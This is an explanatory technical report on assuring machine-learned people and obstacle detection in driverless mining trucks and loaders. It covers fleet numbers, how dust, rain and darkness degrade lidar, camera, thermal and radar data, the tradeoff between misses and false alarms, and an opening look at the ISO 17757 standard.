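# Assuring machine-learned object detection in autonomous mining vehicles in dust, rain and poor light

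## How does a driverless mining vehicle detect people and obstacles?

Autonomous mining vehicles are haul trucks, loaders, drills and other machines that work in a mine with no driver on board. A computer steers each machine along a planned route, and sensors scan the way ahead for obstacles, such as a person on foot, a parked pickup or a fallen rock. The software that interprets the sensor data may contain a learned detector, a model (usually a neural network) that engineers have trained on labelled sensor data to locate and classify objects.

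Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is hard to achieve for a learned detector in a mine because dust, rain and darkness degrade the sensor data, and because established safety engineering methods were developed for software specified in advance and hardware that breaks. How much safety depends on the detector varies with the rest of the system, which in a mine does much to prevent accidents.

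### A truck on the surface, a loader underground

A haul truck on a surface mine travels back and forth between a shovel or excavator and a dump or crusher. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) gives such trucks a payload of 360 tonnes and an empty weight of more than 250 tonnes. A loaded truck therefore weighs more than 600 tonnes, and people in a pickup have little protection if it hits them.

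The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu released the first commercial driverless system, FrontRunner, in 2008. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, each truck carries precision GPS, a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas and dumps, a radio link, and an obstacle detection system that uses radar and laser. *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work*, from the trade magazine Equipment World, also lists a set of gyroscopes among the positioning equipment. A central controller assigns the route. At the loading point, the shovel operator marks on a touch screen where the truck should stand, then releases the truck when it is full.

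The same touch screen shows the position, direction and speed of every mobile machine in the fleet's working area. Each machine reports its own position by radio, so this first defence against collisions needs no detection. It misses anything that does not report its position, such as a boulder that has rolled off a load, a vehicle with a dead transmitter, or a surveyor who has climbed out of a pickup. On-board detection is meant to catch these. The American manufacturer Caterpillar describes the same pairing in *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024), where an "onboard perception system" works alongside "proximity awareness", and the truck slows or stops when it detects an obstacle or anticipates an interaction. Komatsu's description of its obstacle detection mentions light vehicles and other mobile equipment, but not people on foot.

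Mines also keep people away from the trucks. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that a mine is easier for driverless vehicles than a public road because the operator controls the roads and traffic rules, restricts access, and can train everyone who enters. In the slides *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, Michael McNinch, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), writes that mines also suit high-definition maps, contain few kinds of object, and run their vehicles slowly compared with cars. He also lists difficulties, the first of which is dust.

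The typical underground machine is a load-haul-dump loader, a low vehicle that scoops up broken ore in a bucket, carries it along a tunnel and tips it into a chute or a truck. Satellite signals do not reach it, so it has to perceive its surroundings with radar, lidar (laser ranging) and cameras, according to a profile of Caterpillar's automation work by the jobs site Built In Chicago (2023). A common way to locate the loader is to match laser scans of the tunnel walls against a stored map, and to use wheel rotation to track its movement between matches.

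Separation is also stricter underground. The Swedish manufacturer Sandvik sells an access control system that, according to Sandvik's *AutoMine® Core*, "fully isolates the autonomous working environment". Barriers close off the tunnels where driverless loaders run, and if somebody passes a barrier, the machines inside stop. As long as this isolation holds, the loader's own detector protects walls and other machines more than it protects people.

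Full isolation reduces production, however, because work in the zone stops whenever a person enters, and the trend is towards loosening it. Creamer Media's *Flexible autonomous mining improves productivity* (2023) describes a Sandvik feature that switches a zone between autonomous and manual states, so that staffed machines can cross the loaders' routes and share their dump points. Engineering News reported that a prototype loader Sandvik showed in 2020 stopped for a pedestrian in its path without tags or external systems, and that this kind of vehicle must be able to work among people without an isolated area or safety gates. On such a machine, the detector would provide most of the protection that the gate provides now.

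### How many there are

The best current count covers haul trucks on surface mines. *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), by the market-research firm GlobalData, puts the total at 5,684 in July 2026, with 3,843 in China and the next largest fleets in Australia, Canada and Chile. This includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver. A year earlier the total was 3,832, according to Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, and Mining Technology reported that 2,090 of those were in China. If the two counts are comparable, China added about 1,750 trucks in those twelve months and the rest of the world added about 100. The July 2026 total already exceeds a forecast that Singh still repeats, of close to 5,000 trucks by 2030.

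Chinese official figures are higher. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) quotes a China National Coal Association official who counted more than 4,000 autonomous vehicles in the country's open-pit coal mines alone in 2025, up from 88 in 2020. That count probably includes vehicles other than haul trucks.

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April (Komatsu, 2026). CiDi, a Chinese supplier, had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by August (Gonzalez, 2026). Some driverless trucks were converted after manufacture, including 78 at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia (The Construction Index, 2026).

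Figures for underground mines are older and less precise. GlobalData's *Development of tele-remote and autonomous equipment in the global underground mining sector* (2024) estimated 1,145 trucks and loaders, a figure that includes both remote-controlled and autonomous machines. Wimal (2026), a Sandvik director, says in the talk *Scaling Automation Without the Big-Bang* that more than 130 mines use the company's AutoMine system.

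Komatsu needs only one controller per shift for an entire driverless fleet, and CiDi told reporters that one operator can monitor around 100 trucks, as Nordqvist notes. With so few supervisors, nobody is watching for people that an individual truck fails to detect.

### From sensor to brake

An autonomous truck's lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. A pulse takes about half a microsecond to reach a person standing on the haul road 80 metres ahead and return. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes a unit that has 64 lasers, fires more than a million times a second and spins at 600 revolutions per minute. It therefore makes ten sweeps a second, each with over 100,000 pulses. A truck travelling at 40 km/h moves about 1.1 metres between sweeps.

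Radar times radio echoes and measures speed directly, but gives only a coarse outline. A camera records fine detail and colour but needs light, while a thermal camera records the heat that a body gives off. Dust, rain and darkness degrade each sensor's data differently. These sensors are all conventional, in that physics and fixed electronics determine their output. That output is only numbers, either a cloud of points or a grid of brightness values, so the vehicle still needs a way to identify which of them represent a person.

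Driverless mining vehicles detect people and obstacles in two broad ways. In the older one, engineers write the rule. The software estimates the ground surface, groups neighbouring points that stick up from it, and treats any group above a set height on the truck's path as an obstacle, without needing to identify it. The other way uses a learned detector, a network whose internal weights come from training. Engineers feed it many scenes in which human annotators have drawn boxes around people and vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's boxes resemble the annotators', so nobody writes a definition of a person. In operation, the network takes in a new scene and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "light vehicle") and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

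The next steps again follow fixed rules. One rule merges overlapping boxes, and another discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, a number the engineers have chosen.

Tracking then links detections from one sweep to the next, so that a person detected in thirty sweeps is not counted as thirty people. The tracker predicts where each object should appear next and pairs the predictions with the new boxes. McNinch's slides list several candidate trackers for a mining system. Global nearest neighbour picks the set of pairings that fits best overall, while multi-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible pairings until later sweeps show which is right. Both are hand-written algorithms. A third candidate, deepSORT, also compares objects by learned features of their appearance. Many trackers report an object only after it has appeared in several sweeps, which filters out momentary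 false detections. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels a little over two metres while the tracker waits for two more sweeps.

The last steps turn a track into an action. In the NIOSH proposal, a research plan that is not in use in any mine, software extrapolates each object's motion and estimates the likelihood that its path will meet the truck's. It multiplies that likelihood by a preset penalty for the kind of collision, scaled for factors such as angle and speed. If the result is too high, the truck looks for a safer action. These calculations can use fixed formulas, although the plan also includes a learned model for predicting paths. In a simpler design, the vehicle stops for any confirmed object on its planned route that is closer than a set distance. The brake command goes to an ordinary controller.

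NIOSH also considers merging the first stages of the chain. One candidate method combines data from several sensors into a single image-like grid and overlays successive moments, so that a moving object leaves a trail that makes it easier to detect. This makes detection more sensitive but harder to assure, because a fault in one sensor then affects the grid that all the sensors share.

### What the manufacturers disclose

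Driverless trucks do not necessarily depend on a learned detector. Caterpillar comes closest to saying that its trucks use one. In 2022, a consultant for its haulage system said that when the company bought its lidar, dust caused almost 200 stops a day, though the wording leaves unclear whether that was per truck or across the fleet. The trucks now drive through dust at full speed, a change the consultant credited to "machine learning". So some learned step processes the lidar data before the truck decides whether to brake. It is probably a filter that separates echoes off dust from echoes off solid objects, but Caterpillar does not say, and such a filter would do far less than a network that recognises people.

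Komatsu specifies radar and laser sensors but not how its software interprets their data. Sandvik's *Own the new dimension of mining* advertises "3D perception and adaptive intelligence" for the company's newest underground platform, which could mean a trained network or could be marketing. Singh reports that Sandvik's concept drill of September 2026 has sensors that classify people and equipment around the rig. Trained networks are good at classifying objects, so this strongly hints that the drill uses one, though it is only a concept machine. Tonly and LGMG, the two Chinese firms at the top of GlobalData's ranking of truck makers, are not quoted here.

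The uncertainty matters less for the next topic because a hand-written rule and a trained network can make the same two mistakes, and engineers count them in the same way.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can miss an object that is there, or it can raise a false alarm, for example by reporting a dust cloud as an obstacle. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

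A hypothetical test uses 1,000 recorded scenes, 100 with one person and 900 with nobody. The counts below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Confidence threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 23 | 92% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 147 | 98% | 40% |

All three rows use the same network. Lowering the threshold lets through boxes with weaker scores, some of which contain people half-hidden by a berm and others bushes. Misses fall from 20 to 2, and false alarms rise from 5 to 147. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error; to do that, the engineers need a better network or better sensor data.

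False alarms outnumber correct detections by far more in a mine than the table suggests, because people are rare on haul roads. In the table's middle row, the detector raises a false alarm in 23 of 900 empty scenes. On a road where only one scene in a thousand contains a person, 100,000 scenes would include 100 people. The detector would report 92 of them and raise about 2,550 false alarms. Recall would still be 92%, but precision would fall from 80% to about 3.5%, and if a truck braked for every report, nearly all of its stops would be unnecessary. The mine can see the cost of each unnecessary stop the same day, while the extra misses caused by a higher threshold may not come to light for years, so there is commercial pressure to raise the threshold.

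This is the light in which to read Caterpillar's 200 stops a day. Those were false alarms, and getting rid of them is a real achievement. But a filter that discards dust can discard a person standing in dust, and Caterpillar's account has a number for the stops it eliminated and none for misses. The company describes a similar adjustment in the Canadian oil sands, where it developed a way for trucks to recognise ruts in soft, snowy roads and power through them instead of stopping. (It also reports more than 8.6 billion tonnes hauled by September 2024 with no reported injuries from trucks operating autonomously. How far a record like that can stand in for a measured miss rate is a statistical question.)

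McNinch plans to work out acceptable values of recall, precision and mean average precision for mining. Mean average precision, which averages precision over the whole range of recall and over all classes of object, is common in computer vision and useful for comparing networks. It is a poor safety measure on its own because a truck runs at one threshold and "person" is the class that matters. For safety, the relevant unit for recall is the encounter, meaning one continuous episode in which a person is where the machine must detect them. Somebody in view for three seconds appears in thirty lidar sweeps. A truck whose detector misses ten of them may still brake in time, but one whose detector misses all thirty will not.

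### Three terms from safety engineering

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to its inputs. It includes a light beam across a tunnel mouth that stops the loaders when somebody walks through it, but not a rock wall across a disused tunnel, which keeps loaders and people apart without a control system. For the light beam to protect anyone, the beam, wiring, controller and brakes must all work when needed. Engineers call such a chain a safety function. Stopping a truck when there is a person on its path is also a safety function, and the obstacle detector is the first link in that chain.

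ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions on five Performance Levels, from a (the weakest) to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. Level a runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, b from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, c from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, d from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and e from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. The grade also depends on design, including whether a second channel takes over when the first fails and how much of the circuit tests itself. At the weak end of level d, a function fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would have six such failures annually. Each would be harmless unless someone needed the function before a mechanic found the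 fault. The ranges cover only equipment failures, so they don't count a miss by a working detector, such as when it scores a person in dust at 0.4 and the detection threshold is 0.5.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. It starts from a top claim, for example that the driverless trucks at one named pit are acceptably safe for the people who work there, and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be tested against evidence. One claim might be that people on foot stay out of the haulage zone, supported by gate records and training logs. Another might be that if someone does get in, the truck will detect them and stop in time, in any dust up to a stated density and at any hour of the night. The Performance Level of the braking circuit supports part of the second claim, but the rest needs evidence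 about the detector. A regulator or mine manager who reads the case can identify the exact claim they do not believe.

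## What do dust, rain and darkness do to sensors and learned detectors?

A claim that a truck will detect people in dust means little without a stated dust thickness, which engineers usually measure by how much light gets through.

Dust particles, smoke and water droplets absorb some of the light that hits them and scatter the rest in other directions. Every metre of evenly dusty air removes the same fraction of whatever light enters it, so the loss compounds. The transmittance T, the fraction of light that survives a path of R metres, is

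T = exp(−σR)

where σ, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly each metre of air dims the beam. The product σR is the optical depth of the path.

People who work outdoors talk about visibility instead, meaning the distance at which a dark object fades into its background. Contrast shrinks by the same exponential as the light, and a common convention puts the limit of human sight at 5% of the original contrast. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/σ. (Another convention uses 2%, which gives 3.9/σ, so two reports of "100 metres visibility" can describe different dust.)

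Suppose the visibility is 100 metres, so that σ is 0.03 per metre, and a person stands 50 metres from the truck. Light from the person to a camera crosses an optical depth of 1.5, and 22% of it arrives. A lidar's light crosses the dust twice, out and back, so its optical depth is 3 and only about 5% of the clear-air signal returns, even though a human driver could still see the person at that distance.

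| Visibility | σ per metre | Light reaching a camera from 50 m | Lidar signal from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.01 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 30 m | 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

The table uses the same σ for both sensors. This is reasonable for dust because most of the particles that dim the view are larger than the wavelengths of visible and near-infrared light, so they block both about equally. The same σ does not apply to thermal cameras or radar, which work at much longer wavelengths.

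### How thick is too thick for a lidar?

Early measurements for mining came from Australian research on shovels that load trucks automatically, sponsored by the coal industry's research programme, ACARP. CSIRO, the national science agency, and two partners tested two infrared laser scanners and a prototype 95 GHz radar in artificial rain, mist and dust, in conditions that Mining Technology described as far worse than any in nature. They then mounted the sensors on an electric rope shovel at a quarry in Queensland.

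Ryde and Hillier (2009), in *Performance of laser and radar ranging devices in adverse environmental conditions*, put the lasers' limit at a transmittance of 92–93% per metre for targets closer than 25 metres. The loss compounds with distance. At 92.5% per metre, σ is 0.078, visibility is about 38 metres, and a target 25 metres away returns 2% of its clear-air signal. The lasers still measured distance accurately when a video camera could no longer pick out the visual targets. However, the 92–93% limit applied to bright targets.

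*When the Dust Settles* (Phillips, Guenther and McAree, 2017) examined the shape of the light pulses returning to a commercial lidar. Dust began to disturb the measurements once transmittance fell below 71–74%, though this varied a good deal with conditions. The lidar could measure brighter targets through thicker dust. It could still measure the distance to a retroreflector, a surface such as safety tape that sends light straight back to its source, when transmittance was as low as 2%, but it needed 6% for a target of low reflectivity.

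Anyone applying these numbers to a truck needs to know whether they describe the one-way path or the round trip. In dust with 100 metres visibility, the lidar loses a dull target at about 94 metres if 6% is a one-way value, but at about 47 metres if it covers the round trip. In either case, the amount of dust that stops a lidar from detecting a person depends on what the person is wearing. A trial with volunteers in clean reflective vests will give a better result than one with people in dark overalls or in vests caked with ore dust.

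### Backscatter and the choice of echo

Very different clouds can have the same optical depth. Ten metres of plume behind a truck, with σ at 0.15, dims a beam as much as fifty metres of haze with σ at 0.03. A lidar will record the two differently, because dust also scatters some of the light back towards the sensor. The lidar times this backscatter like any other echo, so a point appears in mid-air.

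Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, produced this effect in a garage. They parked a car 16 metres and a truck 40 metres from two automotive lidars and made clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate. A thin cloud 6 metres from the sensor added a little noise but left both vehicles detectable, while a dense cloud in the same place hid both completely. Backscatter was strongest from the near face of the cloud and weakened as the team moved the cloud away from the sensor.

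Phillips and colleagues also found that a lidar measures dust at the leading edge of the cloud, not at random points through it. Software can easily delete isolated points, but a compact sheet of points across the road resembles a wall. *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust* (Goodin, Durst and colleagues, 2013) found that the probability of a pulse returning from dust closely followed the dust's optical depth, with a correlation (R²) above 0.95.

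Nearby dust can return as strong a lidar echo as a person much farther away. The echo weakens with the square of distance, so a surface at 6 metres returns about 44 times as much light as the same surface at 40 metres. If the dust cloud lets through half the light each way, the echo from a person behind it falls by another factor of four. Dust at 6 metres can then match the echo of a person at 40 metres while reflecting less than one per cent as much of the light that hits it.

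In dust, one lidar pulse can produce several echoes, the first from the dust and a later one from whatever is behind it. Many lidars let the engineer choose which echo to keep. "Strongest" mode records the echo with the most received signal, "first" records the nearest, and "last" records the farthest valid one. In thick dust close to the sensor, the strongest echo often comes from the dust, so strongest mode records the cloud, while last mode can still record the road behind it.

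Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared the modes on lidars for a large driverless dump truck, which they were fitting with software written for public roads. In strongest mode the dust cloud dominated the data, while last mode better preserved the ground and the objects behind the dust. In another experiment, the team used last mode while a vehicle raised a dense cloud in front of traffic cones and a mannequin. They coloured each point by its intensity, the brightness value the lidar gives each echo. Points with an intensity of 1 or lower came mostly from dust, or from ground that the dust obscured, while the cones and the mannequin stayed brighter.

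The result supports a simple filter that deletes dim points above the ground, and the team built one. However, ground seen through dust came back as dim as the dust itself, so dimness alone cannot separate dust from a solid object that the dust has dimmed. The mannequin passed the test because it was bright enough in that cloud and at that distance. Otsuki and colleagues presented the comparison as images and gave neither a dust density nor a detection rate. The comparison therefore shows that last mode and an intensity threshold can work, but not how thick the dust can get before they stop working.

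The threshold does not transfer between sensors either, because intensity scales differ between lidars, even between models from the same manufacturer. The team had to set a separate threshold for each lidar.

Last mode can miss a person standing in front of a berm. A pulse that clips the person's shoulder and travels on to the berm may produce two good echoes, and last mode keeps only the one from the berm. Last mode also doesn't help when the dust is so thick that no pulse gets through and back, because the last echo then comes from dust too.

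### Cameras in dust and in the dark

Dust reduces the contrast of a daylight camera image in two ways. It blocks some of the light coming from a person, and it scatters sunlight into the lens, which adds an even grey to the whole image. In dust with 100-metre visibility, the contrast between a dark figure 50 metres away and a pale road falls from 50% to 11%. Software can increase the contrast again, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

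In daylight, there is little noise for contrast stretching to amplify. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about √N from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is uncertain by 1%, so a contrast of 11% is easy to see. At night the same pixel might collect 25 photons and be uncertain by 20%. The contrast of the dusty figure is then smaller than the noise in any one pixel, and only averaging over many pixels can recover it. Dust and darkness together are therefore worse than either alone. A longer exposure collects more light, but a truck at 40 km/h moves 37 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects.

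Headlights make up for the lack of light, but dust scatters some of their light back into the camera. The light crosses the dust twice, as a lidar's does, and the nearest dust scatters back the most, so the camera records a bright haze that hides the road. Lamps that face the camera are even worse. In *Future Mining*, Rahman, Jewel and Madria (2026) list headlight glare with dust, smoke, fog and water vapour as routine causes of poor visibility underground and on surface haul roads. They also report that standard image-segmentation networks fail in dark underground conditions without specialised enhancement.

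### Thermal cameras and tunnel smoke

Thermal cameras need no lamp and typically work at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023) compared one with an ordinary camera, a lidar and a radar in a smoke-filled tunnel. The researchers placed ten panels between 15 and 66 metres from the sensors and fixed heated discs to five of them. Twice, they burned a car tyre in petrol and diesel while firefighters walked among the panels. For each sensor, they counted how many panels remained detectable at each moment.

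The ordinary camera and the lidar failed almost together. In one burn the lidar reached about 5 metres further than the camera, and in the other it failed slightly sooner. The lidar was a surveying instrument that could record several echoes from each pulse, and Ladstaedter and colleagues expected it to do better in smoke than a standard lidar. Their rule of thumb is that a laser scanner measures only slightly further through smoke than the human eye can see.

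The speed of the failure matters as much as its extent. During the first burn, the lidar lost the panel 43 metres away, and 57 seconds later it lost the one 15 metres away.

The thermal camera detected the heated discs almost throughout and followed people over the full 70 metres, though it lost them briefly when flames or very hot smoke crossed its view. The radar detected all five panels inside its 40-metre range with no visible loss of quality. It also detected two firefighters, at about 26 and 36 metres, when the ordinary camera barely showed them. However, the team could not run the radar during the thickest smoke, and they judged its results by eye.

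The thermal camera's success in soot can't be assumed to carry over to a haul road. Soot particles are mostly far smaller than the wavelengths a thermal camera uses, so the radiation passes them with little scattering. Mine dust contains many particles of ten micrometres and more, which are as large as those wavelengths and block the radiation much better. Water droplets can block it too. *4D Radar Semantic Segmentation of People in Field Conditions* (Skog, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a wall of spray in an industrial car wash hid people from the thermal camera as completely as from the colour camera and the lidar.

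Thermal cameras also need a difference in temperature between an object and its surroundings. In the Austrian tunnel, the unheated panels were almost invisible at first because they were as warm as the air around them, and appeared only after the fire had heated them. A person against sun-baked rock on a hot afternoon can be hard to detect for the same reason, even without dust.

### Radar

Automotive radar works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of nearly 4 millimetres. A 10-micrometre dust particle is about 400 times smaller, so it barely disturbs the wave. Dust that cut visibility to 10 metres and rain of 50–70 millimetres an hour had little effect on Ryde and Hillier's radar. In the same dust, a lidar aimed at a target 25 metres away would receive less than a millionth of its clear-air signal.

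The Australian team recommended using radar for a rough outline and lasers for the detail. Obstacles larger than 2 metres stand out in the radar outline, but most people are smaller than that. The team's radar also located a haul truck only to within 0.3 metres, showed clutter in empty space and scanned too slowly for the loading task.

Newer instruments have narrowed this gap. A "4D" radar measures an object's distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. *Real-Time 4D Radar Perception for Robust Human Detection in Harsh Enclosed Environments* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested one on people in heavy dust. They used a closed truck trailer about 16 metres long, with metal strips on the ceiling to produce stray reflections like those in a tunnel. They dispersed increasing amounts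 of a sand mixture while two people in protective clothing walked about, and collected 9,202 frames of radar data. The radar's data hardly changed even at the highest dust levels, when the infrared camera recorded only headlight reflections. At those levels the lidar no longer detected the walls or ceiling, only the reflective labels on people's clothing within about a metre.

The companion paper, *A Lightweight Model-Driven 4D Radar Framework for Pervasive Human Detection* (Liu, Khajepour and Shaker, 2026), counts detections by radar and by an infrared camera in 160 frames, all with both people present. The radar data went to a hand-written classifier that groups neighbouring points and accepts a group as a person if its size and reflected strength fit. The infrared images went to YOLOv8, a widely used learned detector, trained on construction-site images.

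| | Radar with written rules | Camera with YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with at least one person detected | 150 of 160 (94%) | 27 of 160 (17%) |
| People detected, of 320 | 270 (84%) | 40 (12.5%) |
| Frames with too many people reported | about 5% | about 3% |

Both detectors had worked reliably in clear air, so the dust accounts for most of the difference. The team also tested the system in a working mine, where the radar detected a miner about 60 metres away in dust and headlamp glare, while YOLOv8 detected nobody.

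This is good evidence that a radar signal survives dust that blinds a camera and a lidar, but much weaker evidence of how often such a radar would miss a person. At 15 frames a second, 160 frames last less than eleven seconds, and two people in one trailer amount to one or two encounters. To suppress stray reflections indoors, the software also discards everything outside a narrow cone, for example 5 degrees either side of straight ahead. At 10 metres that cone is 1.75 metres wide, and a person stepping out of a side tunnel would be outside it. The classifier uses only radar data, but the system needs a lidar to work out its own movement before it combines successive radar frames. On a moving loader, dust that the radar penetrates could still disable the lidar and prevent the system from combining those frames correctly.

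Skog and colleagues trained a network to find people in 4D radar data, using 67,345 frames from an underground mine, a car wash, a test tent for construction vehicles and a wood. Some sessions included dust, smoke or water spray. The network marks the region of the view that a person occupies. Its best overlap score was 61.2%, which is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover. A detector that scores poorly on this measure may still have found the person. A more serious weakness is that the labels came from a second network, which automatically annotated images from a thermal camera. Where spray blinded that camera, there was no true outline to compare with, so the score cannot measure performance in the conditions where radar would help most.

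Radar also fails in ways unrelated to dust. Its returns are sparse and its angular resolution is coarse. The Waterloo radar has a resolution of 1.4 degrees, so it can separate two objects 60 metres away by angle only if they are at least about 1.5 metres apart. A person beside a parked pickup may therefore merge with it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, note that the usual processing deletes weak returns before any network receives them, and that radar measures only the part of a person's speed that points towards or away from it. That part is small for someone crossing the road and zero for someone lying injured. Skog and colleagues cite the injured person as a reason to measure height.

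Tunnels also cause multipath errors in radar. The wave bounces off a wall before or after it reaches an object, so it returns late and from the wrong direction, and the radar registers a ghost point where there is nothing. Meng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost Points Matter*, report that these reflections cause severe position errors and false alarms when detecting vehicles in tunnels. Their method reconstructs the path of the reflection and moves each ghost point to the vehicle's true position instead of deleting it.

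### Dirt, mud and water on the sensor

Airborne particles also settle on the window or cover in front of a sensor, where they stay after the air has cleared and move with the truck. In the Australian trials, a film of mud or dust on the lens could blind the lasers. Such a film can also obscure a camera's view, and a splash of mud can cover the same part of every image until somebody cleans it off.

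Radar is the best sensor in airborne dust, but it is vulnerable to wet dirt on its cover because water strongly absorbs and reflects millimetre waves. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, a 2025 study from Halmstad University and Volvo Cars, measured the loss through a plastic plate with standard test dust and water on it. A loss of 10 decibels (dB) means that a tenth of the power gets through, and 20 dB a hundredth. Radar power spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Dirt on the cover also weakens the signal in both directions, so a one-way loss of 6 dB halves the detection range. The last column below applies this relation to a radar that detects a person at 100 metres when clean.

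| On the cover | One-way loss | Range left of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry dust | up to 3 dB | 71 m or more |
| Wet mud from fine dust | 10–13 dB | 32 to 22 m |
| Thick wet mud from coarse dust, or a thick layer of water | more than 20 dB | less than 10 m |

These values are for the worst patches on a flat-lying plate, so a whole sensor on an upright bumper would usually lose less. Water runs off an upright cover, but damp dust sticks to it. Once the fine mud dried, the loss fell to 3 dB at most.

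Rain affects radar mainly through the water it leaves on the sensor. *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation* (Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby, 2006), from the German supplier Bosch, identified the water film on the antenna's lens or cover as the main cause of weak performance in rain and snow. *The Influence of the Water-covered Dielectric Radome on 77GHz Automotive Radar Signals* also reports that a thin film causes a considerable loss of power. Raindrops in the air affect lidar more than radar. *Laser radar in adverse weather* (Grantham, Stargardt and colleagues, 1997) correlated missing and false points with rain rate and visibility over a year of tests on targets 500 metres away, in rain of up to 180 millimetres an hour.

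In a single shift, a mine can produce both dust that interferes with cameras and lidars and mud that interferes with radar. Rain or a water cart settles the dust, but the wheels then throw mud onto the radar.

### From poor data to wrong detections

A detector misses a person in dust when too little of the person's signal reaches it. The 64-laser unit that Caterpillar described spaces its pulses about 0.2 metres apart at 50 metres, so a person there might return a dozen points in clear air. In dust, the weaker echoes fall below the receiver's threshold, and only three or four points may be left. A hand-written rule, such as the Waterloo classifier's requirement of at least three points in a group, fails abruptly at this stage. A learned detector usually fails gradually. Its confidence score for the person might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.4, and the box disappears when the score drops below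 the confidence threshold.

These misses occur in consecutive frames, because a dust cloud that hides a person in one frame still hides them a fifteenth of a second later. YOLOv8 missed both people in 83% of the Waterloo frames. If frames were independent, the chance of missing everyone in thirty successive frames would be about 0.4%, and a truck could tolerate a poor detector because it would almost always detect someone in at least one of them. But the camera detector in the Waterloo trial failed abruptly as the dust thickened, so a miss that lasts for a whole encounter is far more likely than this calculation implies.

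Dust also creates false obstacles when the leading edge of a cloud adds a dense patch of lidar points above the road. In *Ghost Detection Using Spatial Features-Intensity Fusion for Autonomous Mining Trucks*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023) report large numbers of these "ghost detections" from driverless trucks in open-pit mines. They consider them a safety problem as well as a production problem because they raise the risk of accidents with other traffic. A truck that brakes hard for a dust cloud may be hit by another truck following close behind.

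The usual training does not ensure that a learned detector's confidence score will drop when the data are poor, so a truck cannot rely on the score to detect poor conditions. The network adds up weighted evidence for "person" into a number z and converts it to a score, typically 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so that z = 4 becomes 0.98 and z = −4 becomes 0.02. Training adjusts the weights until z is high for the people in the training scenes and low for everything else in them, but it does not directly constrain z for scenes unlike those. If the training set has no plumes in headlights, a plume with an upright edge and a bright band across it may activate the same internal features as a person in a reflective vest, and z can reach 4. The score measures resemblance to what the network learned, and it can be read as a probability only for scenes like the ones on which engineers have checked it.

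The same weakness makes misses hard to notice. A uniformly grey image contains no evidence of a person, so z is very low everywhere and the detector returns an empty list, just as it would for a clear, deserted road. In the Waterloo comparison, the camera detector reported too many people in only about 3% of frames but missed everyone in 83%, so most of its failures gave no warning. The team did not publish the detector's scores, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have detected any of the people it missed.

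The Australian team's partial solution to silent failure was to use the radar to judge when dust or rain has degraded the laser data. This requires a second sensor that still works in those conditions, but it doesn't require understanding the network.

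## What do mining rules and machine-safety standards require of obstacle detection?

The manufacturer of a driverless truck and the mine operator share responsibility for its obstacle detection. Most of the relevant international standards are written for the manufacturer, while mining law applies mainly to the operator. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a purchase contract makes them binding, but a mining regulator can order the trucks to stop.

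### The standard for driverless mining machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one standard specifically for these machines, ISO 17757. The current edition is *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines (ASAM) on the surface and underground, along with the control software, radio networks and barriers that support them. Together, these make up what the standard calls an ASAM system (ASAMS). A different standard covers remote control.

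ISO 17757 defines a perception system as a set of sensors that detect, locate and recognise things of interest. The definition does not distinguish between learned detectors and hand-written rules. A separate clause on perception lists four types of failure: the system can miss an object or detect it late, report an object that is not there, put a real object in the wrong place, or misclassify it. Dust and tunnels can cause all four. The clause is only about two pages long, which leaves little room for test methods.

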